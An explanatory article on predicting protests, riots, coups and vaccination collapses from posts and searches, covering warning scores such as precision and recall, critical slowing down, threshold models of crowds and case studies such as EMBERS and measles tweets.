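# Early warning of social instability from platform data

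## What counts as a warning, and how warnings are scored

Early warning of social instability from platform data means trying to predict protests, riots, coups and similar upheavals from records of what people do on online services. These records include posts, reposts, searches, event pages and membership counts. Social instability is a sudden, large change in collective behaviour that disrupts public order or institutions, although the exact definition varies between studies. The Arab uprisings of 2011 prompted much of the research, as analysts wondered afterwards whether anyone could have predicted them.

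A useful warning has to come early enough before the event for a response to work, and be right often enough that people keep heeding it. An analyst who waits for more evidence will usually be wrong less often but will leave less time to respond. How much time is enough depends on the event, and the field uses one name for very different events.

### Kinds of event

The mildest event is a surge, a sudden jump in posts on some subject. Surges happen every day and seldom call for any public response. Researchers try out methods on them because they are plentiful and easy to measure.

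Planned marches are also common. *'Beating the news' with EMBERS* (Ramakrishnan, Butler and colleagues, 2014) reports that EMBERS, an automated system that forecast civil unrest in ten Latin American countries, sent about 40 warnings a day. March organisers usually publish the date and place, and a large police force can prepare quickly. For example, officers told British MPs in the Home Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025) on the riots of summer 2024 that London's police heard on a Tuesday evening of a protest in Whitehall and had about 550 public-order officers ready for it the next day.

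Spontaneous riots leave less time for warning. In Southport, where the 2024 riots began, violence started within seven minutes of a crowd's arrival at a mosque. Over two weeks the police learned of some 800 possible events across the country, from social media and other sources. About 250 took place and about 30 turned into disorder, or roughly one in 27 of the original 800. The police attributed part of that low figure to their work with local communities, so nobody knows how many of the 800 would have turned violent without it. The BBC's *MPs reject two-tier policing claims in 2024 riots* reports that the committee found some forces unprepared for the level of violence, so a day's notice would have helped in several places.

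*Measuring Social Unrest Using Media Reports* (Barrett, Appendino and colleagues, 2020) provides a usable count of unrest large enough to make foreign news. The researchers searched English-language newspapers and broadcasters for reports of unrest in 130 countries, month by month from January 1985 to May 2020. After checking the articles by hand, they kept 581 events, or about 1% of all country-months. This figure partly reflects the definition, since one way for a month to qualify was to rank in the top 2% for its country.

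A fall in vaccination happens over months or years and has no single date, so a researcher has to choose a threshold to define the "event" to predict. How common these events are depends on that threshold. Health services need months to win back parents' trust, so a warning a week ahead would be of little use.

Coups are rare and secretive. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes* (2026) lists more than 490 failed and successful attempts since 1950, or six to seven a year worldwide. Coups often happen suddenly, and an outside government's response depends on the first hours. But according to the same guide, American leverage is strongest much earlier, at the first signs of democratic erosion. A warning the night before would help an embassy protect its citizens but would probably do little to stop the coup.

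Most civil wars under way in any year began earlier, so active conflicts far outnumber new ones. Rustad (2026), in *Conflict trends*, counted 65 active conflicts involving a state in 2025, in 35 countries, the most since 1946. Eight of them were international. The Heidelberg Institute for International Conflict Research added six new conflicts to its list for 2025 and four more retroactively, and that list includes non-violent disputes (*359 Conflicts Globally*). It also recorded 59 escalations of existing conflicts. Anyone modelling the outbreak of civil war therefore has a handful of cases a year to learn from, and diplomats would want months of notice.

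### Kinds of platform data

- Posts show what people are willing to say in public, hour by hour. EMBERS filtered tweets with 614 words and 192 phrases connected with unrest. Location is a weak point. Only about 5% of tweets carried exact coordinates, and Ramakrishnan and colleagues warned that these came from smartphone owners, who tended to be better off.
- Reposts, mentions and follower links show who passed a message to whom. From them researchers reconstruct cascades, chains of adoption in which each person's act prompts others.
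- Searches show private interest, including that of people who never post. Google Trends, the usual source, gives an index instead of a count: the busiest moment in the chosen place and period scores 100, and everything else is scaled to it. A quiet week's peak and a riot's peak can therefore both read 100.
- Event pages state a plan outright, often with a date and sometimes a street. Sign-ups are a poor guide to what follows. Merseyside's chief constable told the Home Affairs Committee that a post with 23 likes and 100 people promising to attend would normally be a matter for a neighbourhood officer. Membership counts of groups and channels have a similar weakness, since joining costs nothing.
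- Some services log everything that happens on them. Wikipedia's edit histories are an example, and online games can supply similar records. *Social Physics* (2026) draws the limit well: such logs are complete histories of events on the platform, but what people said to each other elsewhere stays hidden.

Closed channels are missing from nearly all of this. Merseyside Police could not get into some of those that carried calls to Southport.

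### Detecting, forecasting and warning

The easiest task is detecting an event already under way, which researchers call nowcasting. It can be valuable because posts often appear before official reports. Tracking a wave of protest that has already begun is a similar task. *A Mixed-Methods Analysis of Repression and Mobilization in Bangladesh's July Revolution* (2025) describes models that accounted for about 65% of the variation in the next day's protest activity, with excessive force against protesters as the strongest predictor. Those models could not have predicted the revolution before it began, because they were built on data from the revolution itself.

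Forecasting an announced event mostly means finding the announcement. One part of EMBERS searched for phrases such as "plan to strike" in the same sentence as a future date, and ignored any tweet with fewer than 20 retweets. Football shows why this works. *Using Social Media To Predict the Future* (Phillips, Dowling and colleagues, 2017), a review of 106 studies, describes one attempt to predict the winners of early matches at the 2014 World Cup from tweets, which did no better than chance. Another team predicted when matches would take place to within eight hours, up to six days ahead. Fans know when matches are scheduled but not who will win, and a forecast drawn from their posts can hardly contain more than they know, unless their behaviour reveals something they have not noticed themselves.

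Warning of an unannounced event requires a leading indicator, a measurement that changes before the event rather than during or after it. Rising activity before a scheduled date does not qualify. Kuehn, Martens and Romero found in 2014 that the use of hashtags for Halloween, Thanksgiving and Christmas became more variable, and more strongly correlated with its own recent past, as each holiday approached. But *Critical points in history and social media* points out that everyone already knows the date of Halloween. The 2014 study left open whether such signs also precede unscheduled events.

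*Toward a Geopolitical Crisis Observatory* (2026) defines a weak signal as a small but structured departure from the baseline, consistent with a growing instability. This is more useful than "faint hint", but researchers still have to find out which structures precede upheaval. The candidate with the most theory behind it is critical slowing down, in which a system recovers more slowly from small disturbances as it approaches some types of tipping point.

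### Scoring a warning

Suppose an analyst watches one city for 100 weeks and decides at the start of each week whether to warn of a riot that week.

| | Riot | No riot | All weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 9 | 18 | 27 |
| No warning | 1 | 72 | 73 |
| All weeks | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of weeks watched in which the event occurs (10 of 100, or 10%). Recall is the share of events preceded by a warning (9 of 10, or 90%). The false positive rate is the share of uneventful weeks in which the analyst warned (18 of 90, or 20%). Precision is the share of warnings followed by an event (9 of 27, or 33%).

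Two in three of this system's warnings are wrong, even though it catches nine riots in ten and raises a false alarm in only one quiet week in five. Recall is calculated only from the "Riot" column and the false positive rate only from the "No riot" column, so neither depends on how many weeks each column holds. Precision uses both columns, so it depends on how common riots are. If 50 of the 100 weeks had brought a riot, the same recall and false positive rate would have produced 45 correct warnings and 10 false ones, a precision of 82%. With the same two rates, precision falls below a third for events rarer than one week in ten.

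Plain accuracy, the share of all weeks called correctly, is also misleading. An analyst who never issued a warning would score 90%, higher than the 81% scored by the analyst above.

Many systems produce a score instead of a yes or no, and someone picks the threshold above which to warn. A lower threshold catches more events but also raises more false alarms. AUC summarizes performance across all thresholds. It is the area under the curve that plots recall against the false positive rate, and it equals the chance that a randomly chosen pre-event period scores higher than a randomly chosen uneventful one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Because AUC always compares one period of each kind, it doesn't reflect how common pre-event periods are.

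A model's precision depends on how common protests are in the sample used to test it. In *Spikes and Variance*, Timoneda and Wibbels (2021) studied 130 American protests and 133 periods without one, using only Google searches for the word "protest". Because Google reports search interest as an index, they downloaded overlapping weeks many times and measured how steady the interest was, reasoning that steady interest in a rare term means more than a single spike. With data that stopped a week before each protest, their model reached an AUC of 0.92 and a recall of 0.88. It correctly predicted 110 protests and raised 26 false alarms, a precision of about 81%. But about half of their sample was protests. With the same recall and false positive rate, precision would be about a third in a city that had protests in ten weeks out of a hundred.

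Timoneda and Wibbels also built a day-by-day model, which produced a much stronger result. Protests made up only 0.8% of its observations, and it detected 78% of protest days with no false alarms on average. Even so, the quiet places in the sample had no protest for three months, and about half of all the places had an upcoming protest. A system in daily use would also have to handle cities where small protests happen every week, and bursts of interest that don't lead to protests.

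Lead time is the time between a warning and the event, but it can be measured in more than one way. Ramakrishnan and colleagues distinguished four dates: the date the system issues the forecast, the predicted date of the protest, the actual date of the protest, and the date a newspaper reports it. They counted lead time from the forecast to the newspaper report, so a warning sent on the morning of a march can have a day of lead time if the paper covers the march the next morning. This fairly measures how far the system beat the news, but it overstates the time a police chief would have had to prepare.

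Scoring also requires a rule for when a warning matches an event, and precision and recall can be compared across studies only if their matching rules are similar. EMBERS required the warning and event to be in the same country and no more than seven days apart. A stricter version also required their locations to be within 300 kilometres of each other. Each warning could match only one event. The looser rule is lenient in a country with daily protests, because a warning with the wrong city and the wrong day can still match an event.

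### Tests on past data and recorded forecasts

Most of the evidence in this field is retrospective. Researchers collect past events, gather the data that preceded them, and test whether a model could have predicted them. Careful researchers hold back part of the data for testing. Timoneda and Wibbels, for example, split theirs into ten parts and tested a model on each part after training it on the other nine. This guards against a model that has memorised its examples, but not against choices the researchers made knowing the outcome, such as which events to include, which keywords to count and where the time window begins.

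Elections have a public, exact outcome, so they show how much a forecast's accuracy can depend on which data are included. An early study reported that counting tweets about German parties predicted their vote shares almost as well as polls did. Phillips and colleagues write in their review that when a later team repeated the study, the result depended on leaving out the Pirate Party, which drew 34.8% of the mentions and 2.1% of the vote, and small changes in the collection dates changed the error a great deal. A similar method for tracking President Obama's approval rating had a correlation of 0.73 with the polls in one study and 0.22 in another that used slightly different dates. Failed attempts also tend to go unpublished, so the literature probably makes the methods look better than they are. Phillips and colleagues called for more real-time studies, especially in election forecasting.

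Recording forecasts in advance removes most of these freedoms. From November 2012, EMBERS automatically emailed each warning to IARPA, the American intelligence research agency that funded the work. A separate organisation, MITRE, compiled the list of actual protests from newspapers without the forecasters' involvement. The forecasters therefore could not drop an awkward case or change a date afterwards. Few other systems have been tested this way, and a modest score in such a test is stronger evidence of forecasting ability than an excellent score on past data.

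A recorded forecast still has to beat a simple rule. Barrett and colleagues found that major unrest raises the chance of more unrest in the same country over the next six months by about three percentage points, but that recent unrest predicts future unrest no better than the country's long-run average does. Where protests follow a routine, a system can score well by repeating last month's pattern. *EMBERS at 4 years* (2016) therefore separates events that recur with some regularity from rare or significant ones, and tests the system on the surprising ones.

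## Why a tipping point might announce itself, and when it would not

A method for anticipating surprising events would have to work without relying on announcements or counts of slogans. Critical slowing down is attractive because, in principle, it needs only a long series of measurements and some assumptions about the system that produced them. The idea began in physics and spread to ecology and climate science. Social scientists who study riots and revolutions offer a rival account, in which upheavals grow from causes too small or too well hidden for anyone to see in advance.

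### How recovery slows

Let x be the distance of some quantity from its usual level, for example how far today's number of posts about the police lies above or below normal. News keeps pushing x away from zero, and people's attention keeps drifting back to other things. The simplest equation for this is

dx = −k x dt + s dW

Here dt is a short stretch of time and dx is the change in x over that time. The first term pulls x back towards zero at a recovery rate k. The second adds random shocks of size s, where dW is a random draw with mean zero and variance dt.

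Without shocks, x would shrink by the same proportion every day, and after one time step a fraction exp(−k × time step) would remain. With shocks, today's x is that fraction of yesterday's x plus new shocks unrelated to yesterday. The correlation between the two days therefore equals the surviving fraction:

lag-1 autocorrelation = exp(−k × time step)

In words, it is the share of a disturbance still left at the next reading.

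The variance follows from a balance. Over a short step, x becomes (1 − k dt)x plus a shock. The two parts are independent, so their variances add, and the new variance is (1 − k dt)²V + s² dt. Multiplying out the bracket and dropping the tiny dt² term gives V − 2kV dt + s² dt. Once the system has settled, its variance no longer changes, so 2kV must equal s²:

variance = s² / (2k)

Shocks push x away from equilibrium and recovery pulls it back, so x swings more widely when recovery is weaker. *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, 2023) applied the same two formulas to an ocean current.

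A tipping point can arise when k depends on a slowly changing condition. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, write the standard case as dX/dt = r − X², where X is the state of the system and r is the condition. While r is positive, the system has a stable resting point at X = √r and an unstable balance point at X = −√r. If the system is moved a small distance y from its resting point, y changes at the rate r − (√r + y)² = −2√r·y − y². For small y the y² term is negligible, so y decays at the rate k = 2√r. As r falls to zero, k also falls to zero, the two balance points meet and vanish, and the system moves away to some distant state. Mathematicians call this a fold, or saddle-node, bifurcation.

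The square root shortens the lead time, because k has only halved by the time r has fallen to a quarter of its starting value. In the table, s = 1, the data are daily, and r falls steadily, reaching the tipping point after 100 days.

| Recovery rate k (per day) | Days left | Variance | Lag-1 autocorrelation | Standard error of autocorrelation from 50 readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100 | 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
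| 0.5 | 25 | 1.0 | 0.61 | 0.11 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 2.5 | 0.82 | 0.08 |

Most of the change comes late. The autocorrelation of 0.82 that would make a convincing warning arrives with four days left.

### What fifty days of readings can show

The last column uses Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen's formula for the sampling variance of an autocorrelation ρ estimated from n readings, (1 − ρ²)/n. With 50 readings, an analyst could usually tell a steady 0.37 from a steady 0.82, since the gap is about three times its standard error. It is much harder to tell 0.37 from 0.61, the value at the halfway point, because that gap is only 1.4 times its standard error, and chance produces gaps of that size fairly often. Raising it to two standard errors would take about 105 days of readings at each level, longer than the whole approach to the tipping point.

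The estimate also lags behind the true value because each window includes earlier days. On day 96, for example, a 50-day window still includes days when the autocorrelation was below 0.5. If the whole change took three weeks, as the build-up to a riot might, a 50-day window would combine it with the calm period before. A 14-day window would fit within those three weeks, but the estimate's standard error would start at about 0.25, more than half the size of the total change. Short series also bias the estimate, usually downwards, and *Model-based bias correction for short AR(1) and AR(2) processes* (2020) offers corrections for this.

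Platforms log activity by the second, but sampling more often improves the estimate of k only up to a point. When k is 1.0, fifty daily readings give an estimate with a standard error of about 0.36. More frequent readings over the same 50 days can reduce the error to 0.20 at best, because the limit depends on how many recoveries fit into that period.

A change in variance is easier to see than a change in autocorrelation, since variance rises fivefold in the example, and Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen found variance the more reliable of the two indicators for their ocean data. But variance also depends on the size of the shocks, s. If recovery stayed at 1.0 per day while s grew from 1 to 2.24, variance would rise to the same 2.5 with no tipping point nearby, and autocorrelation would stay at 0.37.

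### The sliding-window procedure

Dakos, Carpenter and colleagues (2012), in *Methods for Detecting Early Warnings of Critical Transitions in Time Series*, set out the procedure that most later studies follow. They simulated a resource under grazing pressure that rose over 1,000 time steps, and the resource collapsed at about step 970. They kept the data up to the collapse and subtracted a smoothed curve to remove the trend. They then computed the autocorrelation within a window half as long as the series, sliding the window forward one step at a time to get a series of autocorrelations.

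The last step tests whether the new series rises. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs of dates in which the later value is higher, minus the share in which it is lower. It runs from −1 for a steady fall to 1 for a steady rise. Dakos and colleagues obtained 0.94.

The analyst has a good deal of freedom along the way:

- Someone has to decide where the series ends. Dakos and colleagues could stop just before the collapse because they knew when it happened, and an analyst watching live data doesn't.
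- Removing too little of the trend leaves a slow drift that looks like high autocorrelation. Removing too much takes out the slow swings that make up the signal. Posts also follow daily and weekly rhythms, which create strong correlations of their own.
- Filling gaps by interpolation makes neighbouring readings more alike, and so manufactures autocorrelation.
- A long window gives steadier estimates but reacts late. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes (2026), in *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, warn that estimates from fewer than about 50 readings can be noisy enough to hide real trends and raise false alarms.

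The usual significance test for tau can mislead because it treats windows as independent. Neighbouring windows share nearly all their data, so their autocorrelations rise and fall together. When each window is half the length of the series, only the first and last windows share no data. Boettiger and Hastings point out that under this test any large enough data set will give a "significant" trend. One of their simulated systems was stable but produced a tau of 0.7 by chance.

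They also measured how often the procedure fails. They used three records: a simulated population, a laboratory population of water fleas and an ice-core record of a past glaciation. To each record they fitted one model of a stable system and one of a system nearing a fold, then generated 500 artificial series from every model. When they set the threshold so that 5% of stable series raised a false alarm, rising variance detected 25% of approaching collapses for the simulated population, 5.0% for the water fleas and 5.4% for the ice core. The last two figures are no better than guessing. Comparing how well the two fitted models explained each series worked much better, detecting 61%, 34% and 100% in the same order. The test was favourable because every artificial collapse was a fold, which is seldom certain in real records. Choosing real records because they ended in collapse also risks the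 prosecutor's fallacy. Repeated trials would help, but they are scarce outside laboratories and a few online settings such as r/place, a shared drawing game with thousands of recorded transitions.

### Transitions that need give no sign

Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues (2026), in *From trends to optimized forecasts*, list four assumptions behind the method. A stable state must lose stability gradually, the shocks must be small and simple, the data must be frequent and good enough to measure recovery, and the underlying condition must change slowly in a consistent direction. Social upheavals can break every one of these assumptions.

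A large outside shock is the clearest case in which a tipping point would come without warning. The English riots of 2024 followed a knife attack on children in Southport, and nobody could have predicted the date of that attack from earlier posts about policing or immigration. Slowing down might still have shown that the country was vulnerable. *Early warning signals* (Boettiger, Ross and Hastings, 2013) explains that as conditions worsen, a smaller disturbance is enough to push a system past its tipping point. An analyst could then have warned that a shock might set off unrest, but could not have said when the shock would come.

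A condition can also change too fast for the system to keep up. Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues show this in *Tipping points in open systems* (2011) with a simple model in which the resting point moves at speed v. The system follows at a distance L behind and is pulled toward the resting point at speed kL. The gap settles when kL equals v, so L = v/k. If the system tips whenever the gap exceeds R, it tips when v is greater than kR. Because k stays the same throughout, variance and autocorrelation would not be expected to rise. On this account, a price increase that people would absorb over five years might lead them to protest if it came in a week.

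Even when a system is losing stability, the warning can be short if conditions change quickly. In *Effect of rate of change of parameter on early warning signals*, Pavithran and Sujith (2021) blew air through a one-metre duct past an electrically heated mesh and raised the voltage until the air began to oscillate violently. Autocorrelation rose well before the onset, while variance began to rise only at about the onset, the reverse of how the two indicators ranked in the ocean data. The faster they raised the voltage, the shorter the warning became, and they concluded that at very fast rates it may leave no time to act.

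Noise alone can also cause a jump, as when random kicks eventually throw a ball out of a valley and over the ridge. The average wait for a jump grows exponentially with the height of the ridge divided by s², so moderately larger kicks can shorten it enormously without changing the recovery rate. Variance may rise, but only because the kicks are larger. Autocorrelation would normally distinguish larger kicks from slower recovery, but shocks are not always independent from day to day. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026) notes that both indicators can rise together when correlated noise changes over time, even in a system that has no tipping point. Platform data contain many correlated shocks, such as a news story that runs for a week.

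Slowing down can also precede harmless changes. Boettiger and colleagues describe a model in which prey numbers decline smoothly as predation increases, yet both indicators still rise.

A real tipping point may show up in some measurements and not others. Suweis and D'Odorico (2014), in *Early warning signs in social-ecological networks*, simulated networks of interacting members and tracked how the members' fluctuations grew as the networks lost stability. They detected the approaching tipping point almost every time when members reinforced one another, but much less often when some interactions were hostile. In the reinforcing networks, the best-connected member gave the strongest signal. A rise in fluctuations did not reveal how close the tipping point was. Niehorster-Cook, Dohnke and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting the Time and Place of Critical Transitions in Socio-Cognitive Systems*,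 found warning signs of when and where simulated people would suddenly shift their collective behaviour. These results make slowing down plausible in societies, but they come from simulations whose rules the researchers wrote.

If the theory does apply, platform data could reveal an approaching tipping point in two ways. Global Tipping Points' *Predicting tipping points* (2023) suggests measuring how quickly a social system recovers from a known event, or tracking its autocorrelation over the long run. The first method looks more promising for platforms. An analyst could record how many days angry posting takes to subside after each police shooting or price rise, and check whether recovery is slowing. This avoids some of the problems with windows and trends, but it requires several comparable shocks before the one that triggers instability.

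### When recovery speeds up

*Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching* (Titus, Gelbaum and Watson, 2019) describes a case in which the usual signs are reversed. The valley keeps its depth but becomes narrower, rather than flattening as it does in ordinary slowing down. Its sides therefore get steeper, and the ball rolls back faster after each kick.

If the valley shrinks to half its width but keeps its depth, the recovery rate rises fourfold. With s = 1 and k going from 1.0 to 4.0, variance drops from 0.5 to about 0.13 and daily autocorrelation from 0.37 to 0.02, which looks like growing stability. But the edge is now half as far away and the typical swing is half as large, so each swing is as likely as before to carry the ball over. Because everything happens four times as fast, escapes come four times as often.

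Titus and colleagues simulated a species that loses territory to a competitor and dies out if its numbers fall below a critical level. Variance and autocorrelation both fell by more than half, yet all 5,000 simulated populations collapsed. Platform data might show the same pattern if a government puts down each small protest faster than the last while the size of protest it could survive keeps shrinking. Calmer data is therefore not reassuring without some idea of which mechanism is at work. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes recommend either using a model of the system to predict the direction of change beforehand or testing for change in both directions. Testing in both directions about doubles the chance of a false alarm unless the analyst also tightens the threshold.

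### Granovetter's crowd

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square. Each has a threshold, the number of others who must already be rioting before that person joins in. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. That brings in the person with threshold 1, the two of them bring in the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

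If the person with threshold 1 has a threshold of 2 instead, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody joins in, because everyone else is waiting to see at least two rioters. The average threshold has only moved from 49.50 to 49.51. Granovetter remarked that newspapers would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a lone troublemaker, although the two crowds are almost identical.

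Platform data could help an analyst estimate thresholds, but only roughly. Records of past cascades show how many of a person's contacts had reposted a call to protest before that person did, which puts a rough upper limit on the person's threshold for reposting. Thresholds for throwing a brick are presumably higher. Even an analyst who knew 99 of the 100 thresholds exactly could not predict whether the crowd would riot or stop after one broken window if the missing person was the one who differed, and platform samples leave out far more than one person in a hundred.

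That example is deliberately fragile, and Granovetter also worked through a smoother one, in which the thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. While the standard deviation stays below about 12.2, the crowd settles at roughly six rioters or fewer. Just above that value, nearly everyone riots. This jump is a fold, the same kind of tipping point as before, and slowing down should precede it. One extra person who joins by chance draws in about 0.2 others in the next round when the standard deviation is 10, about 0.7 at 12, and about 0.9 at 12.2. The disturbance would stop dying away if that number reached 1.0.

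The threshold model allows for a warning, but only if the population is large, its thresholds are smoothly spread and drift slowly, and observers can watch disturbances fade over a series of small protests, which a crowd that gathers only once does not provide.

### Kuran's hidden discontent

The economist Timur Kuran added a reason why even careful observers fail to foresee upheaval. In *Now Out of Never* (1991), on the East European revolutions of 1989, he distinguished what people privately want from what they publicly support, and called the pretence "preference falsification". Someone who dislikes the regime weighs the discomfort of pretending against the risk of punishment for speaking out, which falls as open opposition grows. The balance between the two sets that person's threshold for speaking out.

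Private discontent can therefore deepen for years, lowering people's thresholds for protest, while open opposition hardly changes. Then a small event prompts a few people to protest, their example makes protest safer for others, and the regime's support turns out to have been mostly feigned. The participants are as poorly informed as everyone else, since each knows only their own views. Kuran cites a survey taken a few months after the Berlin Wall fell, in which 76% of East Germans said the revolution had taken them completely by surprise.

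Preference falsification makes public posts the least trustworthy platform data where they matter most, because a contented country and a frightened one would both produce a steady level of loyal posts. Posting might also return to normal quickly after each incident because people delete what they wrote. Searches, anonymous accounts and membership of closed channels should reflect private opinion more closely. A growing gap between what people search for and what they post could be a sign of falsification, provided they believe nobody is watching their searches. But even a perfect measure of private discontent would leave out the other half of each person's threshold, which is how much punishment they expect and are willing to bear.

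Kuran's account also casts doubt on evidence collected after a revolution. Once a regime has fallen, its former supporters have good reason to claim that they opposed it, and the revolution comes to look inevitable. Posts and searches recorded at the time are harder to revise, as long as someone saved them before users could delete them.

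## Looking for slowing down in past posts, searches, markets and societies

If upheavals follow a gradual loss of stability, records from the months or years beforehand should show slower recovery from disturbances. Researchers have looked for this slowing in hashtags, blogs, searches, share prices and the timbers of ancient villages. A convincing test needs records of some periods that ended in upheaval and others that did not, and the researcher has to choose both by a rule that does not depend on the outcome. Few of these studies included periods that did not end in upheaval.

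### Holiday hashtags

The simplest test used events with known dates. For *Critical Transitions in Social Network Activity* (2014), Kuehn, Martens and Romero collected about 477 million tweets from June to December 2009, between a fifth and a third of all tweets worldwide. They counted #halloween, #thanksgiving and #xmas each hour as a share of all tweets, removed any straight-line trend, and calculated variance and lag-1 autocorrelation in 50-hour windows. Both measures rose before all three holidays.

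They also checked how fast variance grew. Near a tipping point, variance should follow a power law, growing in proportion to (time left)^α. If the underlying condition worsens steadily, a fold gives α = −0.5, because variance is proportional to 1/k and k is proportional to the square root of the distance to the tipping point. The exponents for Halloween and Christmas were near −1, the value expected for other types of tipping point, and Thanksgiving fitted neither value.

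Ordinary growth in a hashtag's use could produce the same two signs, rising variance and rising autocorrelation. A hashtag that averages 4 uses an hour typically varies by about 2 through chance alone, and one that averages 400 varies by about 20, so variance rises a hundredfold. Autocorrelation can also rise, because chance hides the daily rhythm of posting when counts are tiny, but as counts grow the rhythm stands out and neighbouring hours look alike. Ruling this out would have required a comparison group of hashtags that grew for weeks and then faded, which Kuehn and colleagues did not have. They did acknowledge that an observer whose record stopped several days early would have to allow for the possibility that no spike would come.

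Their other examples fit the theory's account of outside shocks. The hashtag for Michael Jackson jumped on the day he died and #flu spiked several times, all without warning. Even #trick, which peaked at Halloween because of "trick-or-treat", showed rising indicators only very close to the peak.

### Two undisclosed events in blogs

MITRE, the organisation that compiled the list of protests for EMBERS, also tried the method on unscheduled events. In *Early Warning Signals of Tipping-Points in Blog Posts*, Slater (2012) studied 11,417 posts from 102 blogs over 700 days, or about 16 posts a day. Regional experts identified two major events, on days 529 and 696. Slater withheld the place and the dates because the data were sensitive.

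He tracked the daily number of posts, the share of positive words and the share of negative words. He calculated each series' autocorrelation, skewness (how lopsided the values are) and coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) in a moving window. He then added up how far the three were from their earlier averages, and counted a detection when the total was more than two standard deviations from its running average. To avoid depending on one window length, he repeated this for windows of 30 to 250 days and looked for days when many window lengths produced a detection.

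Negative words gave a warning 33 days before the first event and 12 days before the second. Positive words gave no usable warning of either. The number of posts gave no warning of the first event but gave one before the second, 38 days ahead according to the paper's text and 17 days ahead according to a chart caption.

Slater also set aside two large spikes in posting, on days 447 and 642, because he considered them reactions to events such as the death of an important figure, not tipping points. He may be right, but an analyst watching live could not have made that distinction in advance. He expected a few windows to signal slowing down on most days and set no rule for how many must agree, so nobody can calculate a false positive rate. The method also reacts to both falling and rising indicators, which makes chance signals more likely.

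### The prosecutor's fallacy

Even if warnings had preceded every past event, concluding that a new warning means an event is likely would risk the prosecutor's fallacy. In court, this means treating the chance that an innocent person would match the evidence as the chance that a matching person is innocent. If one person in 10,000 shares a DNA profile and the police search a city of a million, about 100 innocent people will match.

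A researcher can make the same mistake by collecting upheavals, finding rising autocorrelation before most of them, and concluding that rising autocorrelation means an upheaval is near. Boettiger and Hastings showed how this can mislead in a second 2012 paper, *Early warning signals and the prosecutor's fallacy*. They simulated populations that were stable but could still collapse by chance, and kept only the runs that collapsed. Rising indicators were more common in those runs than in the full set, although recovery had not weakened in any of them.

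A stable system crosses the ridge only after an unusual run of shocks in the same direction. Such a run makes successive readings more alike and widens the swings. It also carries the system towards the ridge, where the ground is flatter and the system lingers. The indicators then rise because a chance crossing is already under way.

Suppose 1,000 towns are equally stable and 20 of them riot by chance in a given year. Autocorrelation rises in 300 of the towns, including 12 of the 20 before they riot. A researcher who looks up only the riots will report that a warning preceded 60% of them. An official who watched every town would have seen 300 warnings, of which 12 were followed by a riot, a precision of 4%.

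This objection applies fully to Slater's two events, since he chose the dates because something happened on them. It applies less to the holiday hashtags, because the calendar rather than chance caused those spikes. But Kuehn and colleagues still picked hashtags they knew would spike.

### A collapse of vaccination that did not come

Vaccination suits the theory better than riots do, because confidence in a vaccine usually changes over years. Pananos, Bury and colleagues (2017), in *Critical dynamics in population vaccinating behavior*, studied measles tweets and searches before and after an outbreak that began at Disneyland in California in late 2014. Uptake of the measles-mumps-rubella (MMR) vaccine among the state's kindergartners had been falling since 2010.

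They began with a model of how opinion and disease affect each other. Let x be the share of people who favour the vaccine. It changes according to

dx/dt = κx(1 − x)(−ω + I + δ(2x − 1))

Here κ is how readily people copy one another, I is the share of people infected, and ω is how risky the vaccine seems compared with the disease. The last term stands for social norms of strength δ, which favour whichever opinion is more common.

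When nearly everyone favours the vaccine and nobody is infected, a small group of dissenters shrinks at the rate k = κ(δ − ω). As the vaccine comes to seem riskier, ω approaches δ and k falls to zero. Beyond that point the dissenters multiply and vaccination collapses. Because k falls linearly, it has halved when ω still has half the distance to δ left to cover. In a fold, the corresponding rate halves only when a quarter of the distance to the tipping point remains, so this model allows an earlier warning.

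To test this, Pananos and colleagues collected tweets from March 2011 to October 2016 and sorted them into pro-vaccine, anti-vaccine and other. One set contained about 28,000 American tweets with exact coordinates. Two larger sets relied on the locations in users' profiles, and the Californian one contained about 113,000 pro-vaccine and 102,000 anti-vaccine tweets. The researchers removed long-term trends before calculating variance and autocorrelation, and excluded the roughly three weeks when the outbreak drew the most attention.

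| Tweets | Variance before the outbreak | Autocorrelation before | Coefficient of variation before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-vaccine, California | Rose | Rose | Rose |
| Pro-vaccine, whole country | Rose in both sets | Rose in one of two | Rose in one of two |
| Anti-vaccine, all three sets | Rose in all | Rose in one of three | Fell in all |

The Californian pro-vaccine tweets match the theory best. All three indicators started rising several years before the outbreak and fell after it. Google searches generally followed the same pattern, more strongly in California than nationally. The fall in the last column also fits the model, because the average level of anti-vaccine opinion starts small and grows as the tipping point approaches. Autocorrelation was the least dependable indicator. In weekly rather than daily counts of pro-vaccine tweets, it showed no trend or fell.

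But vaccination did not collapse, and uptake in California began to recover after the outbreak, even before the state's ban on non-medical exemptions took effect. Pananos and colleagues explain this with the feedback in the model: an outbreak raises I, which makes the disease look more dangerous and moves opinion back towards the vaccine. They accept that slowing down cannot show whether a population will cross the tipping point or retreat from it.

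That explanation is plausible, but it makes the warning very hard to score. The warning would have been right if uptake had collapsed, and it still counts as right after uptake recovered, because the population is said to have pulled back before a collapse. An analyst who had named a collapse of vaccination as the event would have to record a false alarm. One who had named a measles outbreak could record a success, but an outbreak also depends on someone bringing in the virus, which can't be predicted from slowing down.

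Researchers could get around this problem by measuring the distance to the tipping point separately, for instance by surveying how risky parents think the vaccine is. They could also compare many regions. If the theory is right, vaccination should fall more often in regions with rising indicators than in others, as long as no outbreak frightens people back. The large collapses that Pananos and colleagues list would make good cases, but all of them began before Twitter existed. They include the fall in whooping cough vaccination in England and Wales to 30% in the 1970s and the polio vaccine boycott in northern Nigeria in 2003 and 2004.

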